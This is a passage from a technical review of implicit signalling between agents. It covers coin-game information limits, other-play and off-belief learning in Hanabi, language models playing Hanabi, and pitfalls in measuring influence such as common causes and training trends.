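This is the *information constraint*. The left side is how much Bob's guess reflects the current toss, which he can know only from Alice's earlier guesses. The right side is how much Alice's guess can still vary once the toss and Bob's guess are fixed. Wittur (2018) explains in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions* that the constraint means the agent cannot use more information than the forecaster sends.

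Now let x be the share of rounds in which both are right. Given Bob's guess, there are four possibilities for the toss and Alice's guess. One of them wins and has probability x. The other three share 1 − x, and their uncertainty is greatest when they are equally likely. A fair toss has 1 bit of entropy, so

1 ≤ H(x) + (1 − x) log₂ 3

The right-hand side falls as x rises above one quarter, so the highest possible x makes the two sides equal. Finch gives the solution as 0.8107. (Cuff and Zhao print .82, which looks like a rounding slip.)

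The players can get as close to the limit as they like, but only by using long blocks of tosses. They agree on a list of guess sequences for Bob, with enough sequences that almost any block has one that fits it well. During each block, Alice chooses guesses that serve the current plan and also signal which sequence Bob should use next. They waste the first block, which hardly matters in a long game.

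At the optimum, each of the three losing outcomes occurs in about 6.3% of rounds. Alice sacrifices a win in only one of them, where Bob is right and she is deliberately wrong. When Bob is going to be wrong, she can use her guess to signal without giving up a win. If she signalled only in those rounds, Bob's success rate y would have to satisfy 1 − H(y) ≤ 1 − y, so it could be at most about 0.773.

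| Strategy | Both right |
|---|---|
| No signalling | 50% |
| Announce the next result in every other round | 62.5% |
| Announce the majority of the next three | 70.8% |
| Long blocks, signalling only when Bob is about to be wrong | 77.3% |
| Long blocks with some deliberate mistakes | 81.1% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from signals that don't sacrifice good rounds, and sacrificing them adds less than 4 percentage points. Similarly, the sender in Cartpole could communicate images with little loss of performance because it encoded them in choices that made little difference to the task.

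### How far the limit extends

Cuff and Zhao show that the limit stays the same if Bob sees only Alice's guesses and not the past results, although the original strategy for reaching it used those results and needs significant changes to work without them. Finch's three-round code works without them. Bob already knows the majority for the current block. If one of Alice's guesses differs from it, the next block's majority is the other result. Otherwise, the majority stays the same.

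Finch also gives limits for games in which both players have information to share. In one, a four-sided coin is tossed and each player knows a different half of the answer. Without signalling, they can win half the time by guessing so that both are right on two of the four sides. Signalling can raise their win rate to at most 73.4%.

Wittur extends the theory to payoffs that depend on two consecutive rounds. The constraint still limits what the players can do, but the proof that they can achieve everything it allows covers only some patterns of play. *Coordination in distributed networks via coded actions with application to power control* (2015) derives a related constraint for a second agent that may see the first one's actions imperfectly. In the paper's application, radio transmitters encode what they know about the channel in their power levels, so they don't need a separate signalling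 channel.

All these limits assume that the players have agreed on a code and can follow it exactly. In *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information*, García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González (2013) had 180 students play the coin game in pairs for 55 rounds at a time. Some informed players made deliberate mistakes to influence their partners, even without a chance to discuss a strategy.

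Thirty pairs played two games without talking, and signalling through actions brought little benefit. In five pairs in the first game, the informed player made mistakes and the partner tried to guess, rather than playing at random or sticking to one choice. These pairs won 31.6 rounds on average. The five pairs that played this way in the second game averaged 27.6. Across all 30 pairs, the averages work out at 27.8 and 24.2, while pairs that never signalled would expect to win 27.5. García-Gallego and colleagues conclude that communication through actions improved payoffs, but this applies to a few of the pairs at best.

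Other pairs could chat for three minutes before each game, and they earned more. The informed player had not yet seen the results, so the chat could only help the pair agree on what a mistake would mean.

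## Signalling to partners who were not trained together

A convention that agents develop in self-play can mislead a partner who does not share it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 separate SAD agents to play two-player Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs, a test called *cross-play*. In one pair, an agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Researchers call working with an unfamiliar partner, without practising together first, *zero-shot coordination*.

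### Other-play

Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of the nine match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Strangers should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without first agreeing on labels.

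Other-play trains agents to make choices of this kind by relabelling the partner's version of the game at random, in ways that leave the rules unchanged:

maximise E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is the relabelling. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. An agent can't learn that "yellow" means "play your newest card", because in the next game its partner may see yellow as green.

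Other-play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents also trained to predict whether their cards were playable, other-play raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. But the designer has to list the symmetries in advance, and an arbitrary convention can survive if it doesn't depend on those symmetries. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

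Cross-play tests usually pair agents trained with the same code, although the goal is for agents from separate teams to work together. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharing code affects the results. They trained other-play agents on Yokai, another cooperative game, using 22 variants of the training code, and kept the 11 variants that played well enough. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same variant. The small difference is reassuring, but one team wrote all the variants, and code from independent teams might differ more.

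### How off-belief learning works

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes arbitrary conventions without a list of symmetries. Its agents interpret every past action as if a fixed reference policy, π₀, had chosen it. The first reference policy acts at random. Since its choices don't depend on what it observes, its choice of hint reveals nothing beyond the grounded information in the hint.

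The method trains a new policy, π₁, as follows:

1. Let agents play with π₀, and train a belief network on those games to predict the hidden cards.
2. When an agent using π₁ has to act, draw a possible hand for it from the belief network.
3. Simulate the agent's action and its partner's reply as if that were the real hand, with the partner following π₁.
4. Use the simulated result to update the estimated value of the action.

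In symbols, if h is everything the agent has observed, the value of action a is

Q(a | h) = E[reward + V(next situation)]

where the average is over hidden cards drawn from the belief under π₀, and V assumes that everyone follows π₁ from then on. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q / T), where a low temperature T makes it choose the best action almost every time.

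The agent therefore assumes that its partner's past moves were random, but expects the partner to make good use of any fact the agent reveals now. In an older approach, *k-level reasoning*, the first-level agent assumes that its partner will keep acting at random, so it has no reason to inform the partner.

Hu and colleagues show the difference with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob earns the team 10 points for guessing correctly or loses 10 for guessing wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, neither of which changes the score. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which loses the team 5 points, or end the game, which earns the team 1 point.

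| Training method | What Alice does | Result with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Uses the light as a code | +10 or −10, depending on whether the codes match |
| K-level reasoning, level 1 | Ends the game | +1 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | Removes the barrier | +5 |

The light would be best for a pair that had agreed on a code. Removing the barrier loses 5 points but works with any sensible partner.

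Hu and colleagues also proved that a given reference policy and temperature lead to only one possible π₁. At the last move of the game, the reference policy determines what the agent believes, which determines the value of each action and therefore how often the agent takes it. The same argument applies to the move before, and so on back to the start. Two teams that never communicate can therefore reach the same policy if they start with the same reference policy and temperature. The proof requires players to take turns, because two players who act at once could settle on different, equally good combinations of actions.

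### Adding one level of inference

An agent that ignores its partner's reasons for acting misses useful information. Hu and colleagues recover some of it by repeating the procedure with π₁ as the new reference policy. This produces level 2, and further repetitions produce higher levels.

Suppose Bob holds a card he knows nothing about, and the only card the team can play is a red 1. Alice can tell him the colour on her first turn and the rank on her second. Each hint deducts 0.2 points, a correct play adds 1 point and a mistaken play deducts 1.

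**Level 1.** Alice says that the card is red. Bob treats this as a random hint, which leaves only a 30% chance that he can play the card. Playing it would lose 0.4 points on average, so he waits. Alice expects this and tells him the rank too, and the team earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points. If the card is anything else, she says nothing, because a hint would lose points without leading to a play.

At level 2, Bob assumes that a level-1 player chose the hint. Such a player names the colour only if the card is a red 1, so Bob plays it immediately. Alice does not have to use the second hint, and the team earns 0.8 points.

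The players have learned the human convention that a hint can mean "play this". The convention follows from how a helpful player behaves at level 1, rather than from an arbitrary choice. In a real game, Bob would be less certain, since Alice might have other reasons to name the colour. Higher levels can build on this convention, for example by treating a player's failure to play a hinted card as a sign that something else is more urgent. An auditor can trace each of these meanings back to the level below.

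### Scores with agents and a human-like bot

The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, where a team that loses its third life scores zero. Clone Bot is a network that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate moves from human games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
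| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, two players can score nearly 21 points without reading anything into each other's choices. Level 2 adds about 2.5 points in self-play and with Clone Bot, and levels 3 and 4 together add less than one. Other-play matches level 4 in self-play but scores only about half as much with Clone Bot, so good cross-play scores do not guarantee good scores with a different kind of partner.

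More inference can also lower scores. With a bot that used rank hints to mean "play", the average score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4, but with a bot that used colour hints it rose from 18.74 to 21.78. The higher levels seem to rely on expectations that only some partners meet. In three-player games with Clone Bot, level 2 scored 14.09, which was higher than levels 3 and 4 and higher than other-play, which scored 12.18.

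These results are good evidence that off-belief learning works better with unfamiliar partners, but Clone Bot is a limited substitute for a person. A person might notice after a few turns that a partner plays unusually and adjust. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief agents can't develop a new convention during a game either.

### What happens with human partners

In their 2020 study, Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Each agent played the same 20 decks.

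| Agent | Average score | Games in which the team lost all its lives |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 15.75 | 45% |
| Self-play | 9.15 | 85% |

The other-play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. In these games, teams kept their points after losing their last life. Under the strict rule, nine of the other-play games would have scored zero, so their average could have been at most 13.75. The self-play average could have been at most 3.75.

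The self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Nearly identical training runs can therefore produce compatible conventions that people still don't understand.

Other-play did not clearly improve on older, hand-written agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, a 2021 paper, reports a best average score of 15 for rule-based agents playing with people. Those agents used an explicit model of the human player and conventions that people commonly follow. The paper reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live. These figures are hard to compare because the players and scoring rules differed, but none of them is evidence that other-play had reached the level of a human partner.

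People may not welcome an agent as a teammate even if it scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play with a learned agent and a rule-based agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study that included off-belief agents. The 241 participants each played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a pool of eight. They then rated each agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and how well they and the agent understood each other.

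The off-belief agents were among the highest rated, which shows that people can prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one. The other-play agent got about the same ratings as the rule-based SmartBot, although it had the best average score when paired with a range of other AI agents. Without the agent that acted at random, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was only 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

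Siu and colleagues also looked for features of an agent's play that predicted its rating. They estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card it knows to be playable lowers its rating by 9 points, on a scale they give as 0 to 35. This estimate is shaky because it compares only seven agents, which differed in many other ways. It is also an extrapolation, since none of the agents made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of moves.

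There is more direct evidence that people dislike moves that look irrational. Participants could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent already showed that the card was unplayable. BAD sometimes made such plays to signal to its partner, but to a person who doesn't know the convention, they seem only to waste a life.

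Researchers now have more data for studying human partners. According to *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, in 2025 Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 human games with up to three players for a human-AI coordination challenge. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses Hanabi to validate questionnaires about teamwork. In the experiment, 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one.

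### Language models as Hanabi players

Language models don't need joint training to attempt Hanabi, because they can read the rules and explain their choices in words. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* reports tests of 17 models, including o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Grok-3, Grok-3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-3-235B-A22B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Medium 3. The researchers compared three ways of presenting the game:

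| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Watson | The visible cards, the tokens, the discards and what each player has learned directly from hints |
| Sherlock | The same, plus a software-generated list of what each card could be, strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities |
| Mycroft | Its own notes and reasoning from the previous turn, in place of the software's list |

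Teams kept their points even if they lost all their lives. With the Watson prompt, models designed to reason at length before answering generally averaged more than 13 points, while the others averaged less than 10. The Sherlock prompt raised the average by 4.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.6 for o4-mini, and lowered it by 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points.

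When the models had to keep their own notes, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with Sherlock, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower. A player who has lost track of what a partner knows can't reliably work out why the partner gave a hint, so some failures that look like misread intentions may be failures of memory.

Most of these teams consisted of copies of one model. In a test with the Mycroft prompt, the researchers put one Grok-3-mini player in teams of o4-mini players. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. SAD agents, by contrast, did very badly with unfamiliar partners.

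This does not necessarily mean that language models are good at interpreting the actions of unfamiliar partners. A team that relies little on conventions loses little when a newcomer doesn't share them. At level 1 of off-belief learning, for example, self-play and cross-play scores are nearly equal. The test also covered only one pair of models, and both had received the same instructions.

The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Training it to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning on another language model's ratings of individual moves worked much better, raising the Sherlock score from about 4.8 to 12.3, within about 3 points of o4-mini. The training taught the model more than Hanabi conventions, because its success rate also rose from about 61% to 72% in a different cooperative game, in which ten players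 guess numbers that must add up to a hidden total.

### Do language models understand why a partner gave a hint?

A game score doesn't show whether a model understood a hint or simply played the cards well. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore collected three written statements about each hint. The hinter explained the reason for it and predicted how the recipient would interpret it, and the recipient said what it thought the hinter meant. Another language model then scored how well the recipient's interpretation matched the hinter's reason (first-order) and how well the hinter's prediction matched that interpretation (second-order).

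They tested 14 models in teams of five: Llama-3.1 in three sizes, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4 Scout and Maverick, GPT-4.1 with its mini and nano versions, Qwen3-8B and 30B, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows five of these models, with game scores converted to the usual 25-point scale.

| Model | Game score | First-order score (out of 100) | Second-order score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
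| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 | 87.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.9 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 62.0 | 20.7 |

Every model was better at interpreting hints (first-order) than at predicting how a partner would interpret them (second-order). Game scores correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner matters more than predicting how the partner will understand you.

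The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because more capable models may be better at both playing Hanabi and explaining hints. Llama-3.3-70B interpreted hints much better than Qwen3-30B but scored far fewer points, so understanding hints is not enough to play well. The second-order score also depends on both players, because a hinter can make a sensible prediction and still score poorly if the recipient misreads the hint.

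Scores also depend heavily on how the test is set up. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7.5 points here, but in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* it averaged 14.2 with two players and a simple prompt, and was the best model with five players and the Watson prompt. The models named here date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

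## Measuring whether one agent's behaviour informs another's decisions

A good Hanabi score shows that a team plays well, but not whether its players read anything into each other's actions. To find that out, a researcher has to answer three separate questions:

1. Does the sender's behaviour depend on its private information?
2. Does the receiver respond to that behaviour?
3. Does the response raise the team's reward?

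*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) introduced two terms, both defined for messages. A sender shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and a receiver shows *positive listening* if some message makes it behave differently than silence would. Almost any pair of agents will meet these definitions slightly, so the degree is what matters.

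*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) made both tests stricter. Its signalling test checks whether the message still depends on certain observations once everything else the sender saw and did is known. This is useful for actions, which usually depend on many things. The front table carrier's steps depend on the weight of the table, which both carriers can feel, and on the obstacle, which only she can see. Her partner can learn something new only from the obstacle's effect on her steps.

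The modified listening test requires the receiver to respond differently to the actual message than to at least s others. An agent that stops whenever it hears anything passes the original test, but fails this one when s is 2 or more because it can't tell one message from another.

### The main measures

In the table, m is Alice's message, a is her action, b is Bob's action and I is mutual information.

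| Measure | Formula | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | I(m; a) | Ignores Bob, and misses messages about anything except Alice's next action |
| Instantaneous coordination | I(m; b), pooled over all games | Misses responses that depend on the situation, and counts common causes |
| Causal influence of communication | I(m; b) within each situation, with the experimenter setting m | Covers only Bob's next action, and does not show that he benefits |
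| Transfer entropy | I(earlier m; b now), given Bob's earlier actions and the context | Counts any common cause missing from the context |
| Directed information | The sum over time of I(m so far; b now), given Bob's earlier actions | Also counts common causes, and depends on who is assumed to act first |

In implicit communication, Alice's action replaces her message, so speaker consistency is the mutual information between her private information and her action. For the table carrier's drift, this is 0.53 bits.

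Instantaneous coordination can be zero even when the receiver always uses the sender's message. Suppose Alice always announces truthfully which of two actions she will take. In half the games Bob does best by matching her action, and in the other half by taking the opposite one. He always makes the best choice, so her message determines his action within each game. Across all games, however, he takes each action equally often after either message, so the score is zero.

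Averaging over time can also hide listening. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to influence each other through messages, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in less than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high only when the researchers limited the analysis to moments of high influence. That comparison is partly circular, because it selects the moments when receivers responded.

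Causal influence of communication avoids the problem by trying different messages in the same situation. It is closely related to the influence reward described earlier. If it weights each message by how likely Alice is to send it, she scores zero when she always sends the same message in a given situation, even if a different message would change what Bob does. Weighting all the test messages equally solves this.

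None of these measures shows whether communication improves the team's performance. Lowe and colleagues recommend comparing the rewards of agents trained with the channel and agents trained without it. Cutting the channel after training can mislead, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the messages contained no useful information. Removing the foragers' trails after training had a similar drawback.

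Across 100 training set-ups for each of two games, Jaques and colleagues found that agents influenced more by messages also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. This fits the idea that the messages were useful, but better-trained agents might be both more responsive to messages and more successful.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues showed that agents can appear to communicate even when no information reaches the receiver. Two agents could exchange messages before playing *matrix games*, in which a table gives each player's reward for every combination of actions. Each agent had its own rewards, so their interests only partly overlapped.

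When the rewards stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When the researchers then drew new rewards at random for each round, the agents' messages began to predict their actions. In the smallest games, speaker consistency was 0.187 nats (about 0.27 bits), compared with 0.001 nats for random messages. A plot of one agent's choices seemed to show the agent announcing what it would do.

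The researchers then repeated the training with parts of the system changed:

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered instead of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Speaker consistency, which measures how well an agent's messages predict its own actions, was about the same when agents received random messages instead of the real ones. The messages' usefulness therefore can't explain why they came to predict actions. Rewards also hardly changed, averaging 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random ones in the smallest games.

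The causal test gave the same result. The formula should give zero when messages have no effect, but the published influence scores start at the natural logarithm of the number of messages. After subtracting this offset, the average influence was about 0.02 nats in the smallest games and zero, to three decimal places, in the largest.

The effect arose because the same layers of the network produced both the action and the message, and those layers learned to sort situations by which action was best. Even an untrained message output therefore tended to vary with the action. Lowe and colleagues say that the effect disappears completely with separate networks, but about a quarter of it remained in the games with four actions.

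The receivers also had little to gain from using the messages. A network trained to predict the other player's action did about as well with the rewards alone as with the rewards and the message. In the terms used here, the messages were at most cues, because nothing had shaped them to inform the other player.

### Two agents and one light

A common cause can produce the opposite error and make two agents seem to influence each other, as in the earlier example of two pursuers and an evader. Suppose a light turns red or green at random. Alice and Bob both step left on red and right on green. Each goes left half the time, and they always match, so their actions share 1 bit:

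I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

If Alice is forced to step left whatever the colour, Bob still goes left half the time, as before, so she has no influence on him.

Taking the light into account does not show whether Alice's action influences Bob's. Once the colour is known, Alice's action gives no further information about Bob's, and the shared information falls to zero. This happens both when Bob responds to the light himself and when he never looks at it and copies Alice a moment later.

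| | Bob watches the light | Bob copies Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Information their actions share | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, once the colour is known | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Bob's step when Alice is forced left on green | Right | Left |

These two cases produce identical records of colours and steps, so telling them apart requires changing Alice's action rather than collecting more passive observations.

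Transfer entropy has the same problem. If Bob obeys the light one step later than Alice, her last step predicts his next one perfectly, and the measure gives 1 bit of influence at every step. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (Dubnov, 2026) gives a similar warning about agents that follow a common command.

Directed information is useful when each agent affects the other, but it must attribute the shared bit to one of them. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) restates a conservation law for this measure, under which the flows in the two directions add up to all the information that the two sequences share. If Alice and Bob obey the light at the same instant, the formula in the table attributes all the shared information to Alice, or to Bob if their names are swapped.

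### Mistaking a training trend for influence

The training schedule is an easily missed common cause of correlation between learning agents' behaviour. Suppose Alice and Bob train separately and never meet. Each cooperates half the time in the first half of training and never in the second. Overall, Bob cooperates 25% of the time. But if Alice has just cooperated, training must be in its first half, so the chance that Bob cooperates is 50%.

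Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often non-stationarity causes a transfer entropy test to detect influence that doesn't exist. They trained agents in two games for 12,000 rounds while gradually reducing random exploration. They then paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other, and compared each pair's transfer entropy with 200 versions in which they had shuffled one agent's actions. A sound test should flag about 5% of such pairs, but this one flagged 100% in a public goods game and 99.95% in a congestion game.

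An analyst can drop the early rounds, add training time to the context, or divide training into blocks and shuffle actions only within each block, so that the shuffled data keep the trend. The table shows how many unconnected pairs each of these three remedies still flagged.

| Remedy | Public goods, 1 learner | Public goods, 4 learners | Congestion, 4 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
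| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Add training time to the context | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, though no remedy worked fully in the public goods game with four learners. They also added artificial links of known strength to check that the corrected tests could still find real influence. At one strength, shuffling within blocks found 82.5% of the links in the public goods game, compared with 58.0% when training time was part of the context.

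In another check, some agents followed a fixed schedule and ignored everything they observed, so nothing could influence them. The uncorrected test still flagged learners as influencing them in 94% of pairs. Dropping early rounds or shuffling within blocks reduced this to about 6%. In the other direction, where the fixed-schedule agents could influence learners, the test flagged 57.5% of pairs when early rounds were dropped and 43.2% with shuffling within blocks. Shuffling did worse because it also discards real influence that changes as slowly as the trend.

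These checks are unusually thorough, but they do not rule out the possibility that two agents appear linked because both respond to a common input. In the public goods game, all agents saw how many had cooperated in the last round. The test that drops early rounds found 593 of 600 real links through this shared signal. Papadopoulos and Psannis acknowledge that the test may have been detecting the common input instead of the influence.

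### When the action also changes the world

Actions are harder to test than messages, because an experimenter can change a message without changing anything else. If someone pushes the front carrier to the left, the table pulls the rear carrier left too, so his next step may be a response to that pull rather than to anything he infers about the obstacle. The agent that released its trapped partner had a high influence score for a similar reason.

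*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an action's effect into the part that passes through agents' later actions and the part that passes through changes in the world. In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The method estimates that treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at one step. It attributes 45.6% of the override's effect to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

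The 45.6% also includes how they would have responded to the patient's new condition, so it does not isolate what they would have learned from the override. This work builds on a measure from *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) that follows an action's effect through a chosen set of agents and has the same limitation.

A researcher can isolate the effect of information by changing only what the receiver sees. The basic influence reward of Jaques and colleagues does this by changing only Alice's action in the input to Bob's policy. Their version with a learned model of other agents predicts Bob's action at the next step. By then, Alice's action may have changed the world, so this version mixes the effect of the information with the effect of that change.

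*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on whether explicit messages change agents' movements. The researchers put trained predators in an empty arena and sent them messages announcing prey to the north, south, east or west. The agents generally became more likely to move in the announced direction, and since there was no prey, only the message could explain the change. The effect was less clear for "west" because these agents already tended to go west.

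Editing the actions an agent observes can make its observation inconsistent. For example, Bob might see Alice step right while the table moves left, and a network that has never encountered this combination may respond unpredictably.

An experiment can also keep the resulting state the same and change what caused it. Suppose the rear carrier steps left 50% of the time normally, 70% of the time when a motor that can't detect the obstacle pulls the table left, and 90% of the time when the front carrier pulls it equally hard. The pull itself accounts for 20 percentage points, and his belief that she had a reason for it accounts for another 20. This comparison works only if he knows which of them is pulling.

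The letter example allows a similar test. If agent 3 responds differently to the same hand-over depending on whether agent 1 could have reached him directly, he is taking agent 1's choice into account.

If the receiver's beliefs are available, a researcher can compare them with what grounded information alone would support. For a true fact x, the extra information is

log₂ b_full(x) − log₂ b_grounded(x)

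In the earlier Hanabi example, Alice's choice of hint raised Bob's confidence in his red card from 30% to about 90%, which adds log₂(0.9 / 0.3) ≈ 1.6 bits. Foerster and colleagues' 40% estimate for Hanabi conventions came from this kind of comparison. This comparison doesn't measure whether Bob acts on his belief, so it needs to be combined with a test of his behaviour.

### Recent methods and how researchers checked them

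Dubnov estimates influence by training two networks to predict an agent's next action, one with the messages it received and one without:

gain = average of log₂ p(b | context, messages) − log₂ p(b | context)

The test used a simulated four-limbed walker in which each limb's controller received force readings from the other limbs. When one limb failed and central control dropped out, the readings improved predictions by 2.28 bits per action. The standard deviation across the predictors' training runs was 2.32 bits, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

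Dubnov used shuffled messages as a control and measured how well the walker kept to its route. After the double failure, the walker's average error was 1.61 with readings from other limbs and 2.40 when each limb had only its own. The controller adds the readings directly to each limb's command, so some influence was built in. The score measures only how much of that influence the method can detect.

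For groups of language-model agents, most evidence concerns coordination in general. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden total. They could not see each other's guesses and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. One test asks whether the group's error V predicts its next error better than the individual guesses Xₖ do:

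score = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next)

A positive score suggests that the group contains information that its members do not have separately. Riedl compared the results with simulated groups that did not coordinate, and with data shuffled so that either the agents' identities or their timing no longer matched.

Combining all 600 groups gave very strong evidence of coordination. But when groups were tested individually, only about 3.5% gave a significant result at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance alone. The effect may be small and spread over many groups, but the test clearly does not reliably show whether any one group is coordinating.

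A different test measured how well three agents' guesses, taken together, predict the group's next error. The guesses predicted it only when the prompt told agents to think about what others might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between prompts, so the third question remains open.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that claims about such groups should rest on tests like these. The tests are a better standard than impressions from transcripts, but they don't show who influenced whom. The shared feedback in Riedl's game works much like the light, except that the agents' own guesses also affect it. Riedl makes no claim about causal direction beyond the order of events.

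*CASPIAN* (2026) tries to trace influence between individual agents to detect attacks that spread through a group. It estimates transfer entropy separately for messages, shared memory, tools and task execution. "Influence" here means only that one agent's activity helps predict another's, so the links it finds could come from a common cause, and an investigator would need to check them.

Language models also make direct intervention easy, because a researcher can delete one item from the input and run the model again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) does this with pieces of text that support a known answer. For each piece, it removes the text, collects four new answers, and checks whether the model still gives the answer that the piece supported. If the model would have given that answer anyway, the piece does not count as influential, even if the model relied on it. In a team, this test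 could therefore miss an observer who reads a partner's action correctly but already had enough evidence to make the same choice.

Abrahamsson and colleagues intervened on a whole group by separating the agents' stores, which ended their joint success. This result answers the questions about response and reward together, without an estimate of any information measure.

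## Human-robot studies that compare implicit and explicit signals of intent

Researchers can ask a person working with a robot what she thinks it will do next, or time how soon she acts on her guess. Comparing an implicit signal fairly with an explicit one is harder, because the two rarely give her the same information at the same moment.

Suppose a robot is about to turn left. Someone watching its path is 60% sure of this after one second and 95% sure after three. A second robot takes the same path but also says "turning left" after one second. The second robot gives people more information earlier, so they will probably get out of its way sooner even if speech is no better a channel than motion. A light with a known meaning might do just as well, and words spoken after three seconds would add very little. Most of the experiments below have some version of this *confound*, a second difference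 between the conditions that could explain the result.

### Adding gaze to deliberate gestures

Breazeal and colleagues asked 21 people to teach Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then have it switch them all on. Leonardo did not speak. In one condition, it nodded or shook its head only when someone asked it a question, and looked at a button just before pointing to or pressing it. In the other, it added the gaze and shrugs of confusion described earlier and looked at people's faces.

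The researchers had usable video of 18 people, nine in each condition. The table shows how long the participants took, grouped by the number of errors in the session.

| Errors | With the added cues | Deliberate gestures only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 64 s | 82 s |
| 2 to 4 | 119 s | 184 s |
| More than 4 | 118 s | 401 s |
| All sessions | 101 s | 175 s |

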